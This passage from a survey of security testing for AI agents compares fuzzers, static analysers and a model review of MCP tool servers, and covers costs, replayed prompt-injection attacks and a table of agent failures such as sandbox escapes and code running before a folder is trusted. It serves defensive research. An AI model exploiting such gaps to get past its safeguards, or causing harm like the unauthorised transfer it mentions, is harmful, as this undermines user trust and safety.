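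No published generator seems to cover the moment before an agent starts work. The fuzzers described so far all begin with an agent or tool that is already running. Until version 2.1.90, for example, Claude Code on Windows could run a program from a newly opened project before the user had agreed to trust it. The oracle for this case would be simple, because no program from the project folder should run before the user agrees.

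Only about a third of the 29 flaws therefore have both a published generator and a suitable oracle, and nearly all of those are in shell commands. This is partly because researchers have built few fuzzers for whole coding agents. Some of the missing generators and oracles look much easier to build than ToFu was.

### Six analysers on 273 servers

There is a better comparison for MCP tools, although it included no manual tester. Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu and five other analysers on the same 273 servers. Like ToFu, ToolFuzz and VIPER-MCP run the tools. CodeQL searches source code for patterns that often indicate a security fault. Cisco's scanner checks tool descriptions for suspicious wording and compares them with the code. The fifth analyser was Claude Sonnet 5, which reviewed each tool once.

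| Analyser | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu | What a flag means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 119 | 71 | The model judged a tool unsafe |
| ToFu | 118 | – | A person confirmed a bug that ToFu had triggered |
| CodeQL | 95 | 56 | Code matched a security rule |
| ToolFuzz | 92 | 56 | An agent hit an error or gave a wrong answer |
| VIPER-MCP, code analysis | 48 | 36 | An argument could flow into a dangerous function |
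| VIPER-MCP, confirmed | 11 | 7 | An agent made a call that VIPER-MCP judged an exploit |
| Cisco's scanner | 46 | 23 | A description looked risky or didn't match the code |

These totals can't be used to rank the analysers. ToFu flagged 147 servers, of which 118 remained after people reviewed its reports. Ananto and colleagues did not review the other tools' results in the same way. A server can also have many ToolFuzz failures without exceeding its scope.

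Some overlap with ToFu's results would also occur by chance. ToFu flagged 43% of all the servers, so it would have flagged about 43% of any servers picked at random. It flagged half of the servers that Cisco's scanner flagged, which is barely better than chance. For VIPER-MCP's code analysis the share was 75%, probably because both tools look for arguments that reach files, commands or network addresses.

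On a server that connects to Google Workspace, CodeQL raised 59 alerts and ToFu raised none. The test environment had no Google account, so only one of the server's tools ever succeeded, and ToFu could gather almost no information. CodeQL doesn't need an account, but the rules behind its alerts were mostly about matters other than tool arguments, such as writing sensitive values to a log. Neither result shows whether the tools stay within their scope.

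On another server, for the content-management system Directus, VIPER-MCP's code analysis and ToFu both flagged a tool that would connect to addresses it should refuse. VIPER-MCP's agent then tried the tool with an ordinary public address and did not confirm the bug. ToFu triggered it by sending hostile addresses directly.

ToFu flagged eight servers that no other analyser flagged. This count understates its contribution because it excludes any server that another analyser flagged for any reason. For example, ToFu found a path-traversal bug and a tool that connected to forbidden addresses on a server for Facebook, but that server isn't counted because CodeQL also flagged it, under unrelated rules. Ananto and colleagues don't report how many individual bugs only ToFu found.

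Of the methods compared here, the model's review is the most like a person reading the code. On a server for the Sitecore publishing system, where ToFu couldn't log in, the review flagged seven tools, two of them because the server would fetch any address a caller supplied. It flagged nothing on a server that runs shell commands, where both ToFu and VIPER-MCP's agent confirmed a command injection. Reading code doesn't require a working login, but it can miss a fault that running the tool would expose.

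### What a finding costs

Published costs come in units that nobody can convert into one another with any confidence.

| Work | Cost | Result | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ChainFuzzer* on 20 agents | 120.8 million tokens and 68 hours | 365 vulnerabilities | About 331,000 tokens and 11 minutes |
| ToFu, one complete run | Two model calls and 60 seconds for each of about 1,500 tools | About 430 unreviewed candidates | About 3.5 minutes |
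| VeriGrey on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 | At most 9,700 agent runs | About 600 injection tasks | At most 16 runs |
| VeriGrey on Gemini CLI | At most 100 agent runs | 9 injection tasks | At most 11 runs |
| Gray Swan's contest | $40,000 in prizes | 8,648 successful attacks | $4.63 |

*ChainFuzzer* reports finding 3.02 vulnerabilities per million tokens. It made 236,000 tool calls, or nearly 650 for each vulnerability, and took an average of 19 minutes to find the first one in an agent. Its vulnerability count includes some tools that are meant to run commands, so each finding that breaches somebody's policy took more tokens and tool calls than these averages.

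ToFu needs a model only before fuzzing starts. On the same 273 servers, VIPER-MCP made 39,982 model calls, ToolFuzz 21,614 and Cisco's scanner 4,915.

The contest's $4.63 is the most misleading figure in the table. It leaves out the participants' time, the organisers' work and the cost of running the models, and it counts every variation of an attack as a new result. The benchmark that the researchers built from the contest suggests that participants succeeded on about 380 combinations of model and scenario, which works out to about $105 in prizes per combination. That is still cheap because most of the labour was unpaid.

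The figures for the automated methods also leave out people's time. Ananto and colleagues don't report how long they spent reviewing ToFu's 508 candidates. At an hour per candidate, the time Maaz and colleagues' experts spent per bug, the review would have taken one person about 13 working weeks, compared with about 25 hours for one complete fuzzing run.

Setting up a search takes skilled work too. Zhang and colleagues devised ten injection tasks for Gemini CLI that a program could check, and wrote separate oracles for the ten OpenClaw skills. AgentDojo's tasks came with oracles that others had already written. Dziemian and colleagues had to build 41 scenarios, some from copies of real software projects, before anyone could attack them. Manual and automated testing both require most of this work, since both need a target and a way to tell whether an attack worked.

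Once the environment exists, an evaluator can rerun an automated search on every new version for the cost of the computing, while repeating a contest requires bringing participants back. But a program can also replay attacks that people have found. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, which let them test two models that had not been in it. Of these attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

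Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time when replayed on the contest's other models, but none that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. An evaluator with little money would therefore learn more by replaying a few attacks that worked on a strong model than hundreds that worked on a weak one.

Saved attacks shouldn't replace a new search, though. Nasr and colleagues tested Meta's SecAlign model, trained to resist injection. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time.

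### Which methods have found which failures

Each entry below names a published case. A dash means none of the works cited so far includes one, which doesn't prove the method would fail. The last column covers contests, reviews, bounties and tests that people designed by hand, and some of those people may have used automated tools.

| Failure | Generated policies or commands | Fuzzing a tool's arguments | Search using an agent | People |
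|---|---|---|---|---|
| A policy engine decides a request wrongly | Cedar's differential testing | – | – | – |
| A checker misjudges a shell command | *ParseGap*, on eight coding agents | – | – | Plaskett: ten fixed flaws |
| A tool reaches beyond its scope | – | Ananto and colleagues: 79 bugs | VIPER-MCP: 106 vulnerabilities | – |
| One tool lacks a limit that the others have | – | – | Zhang and colleagues: Gemini CLI's shell | *Ring-0 by Default*: marker files |
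| Planted text leads to a harmful call | – | – | Zhang and colleagues: AgentDojo | Dziemian and colleagues: 8,648 attacks |
| Tools cause harm only in combination | – | – | *ChainFuzzer*: 302 vulnerabilities | – |
| Isolation software has a flaw | – | – | Trail of Bits: virtual-machine escapes | Vercel's bounty: the KVM flaw |
| A trusted program acts on the agent's file | – | – | – | Pillar: Cursor's hooks |
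| Code runs before the user trusts a folder | – | – | – | Plaskett: four fixed flaws |
| An agent does harm with no attacker involved | – | – | *Who Tests the Testers?*: a transfer to an old account | – |
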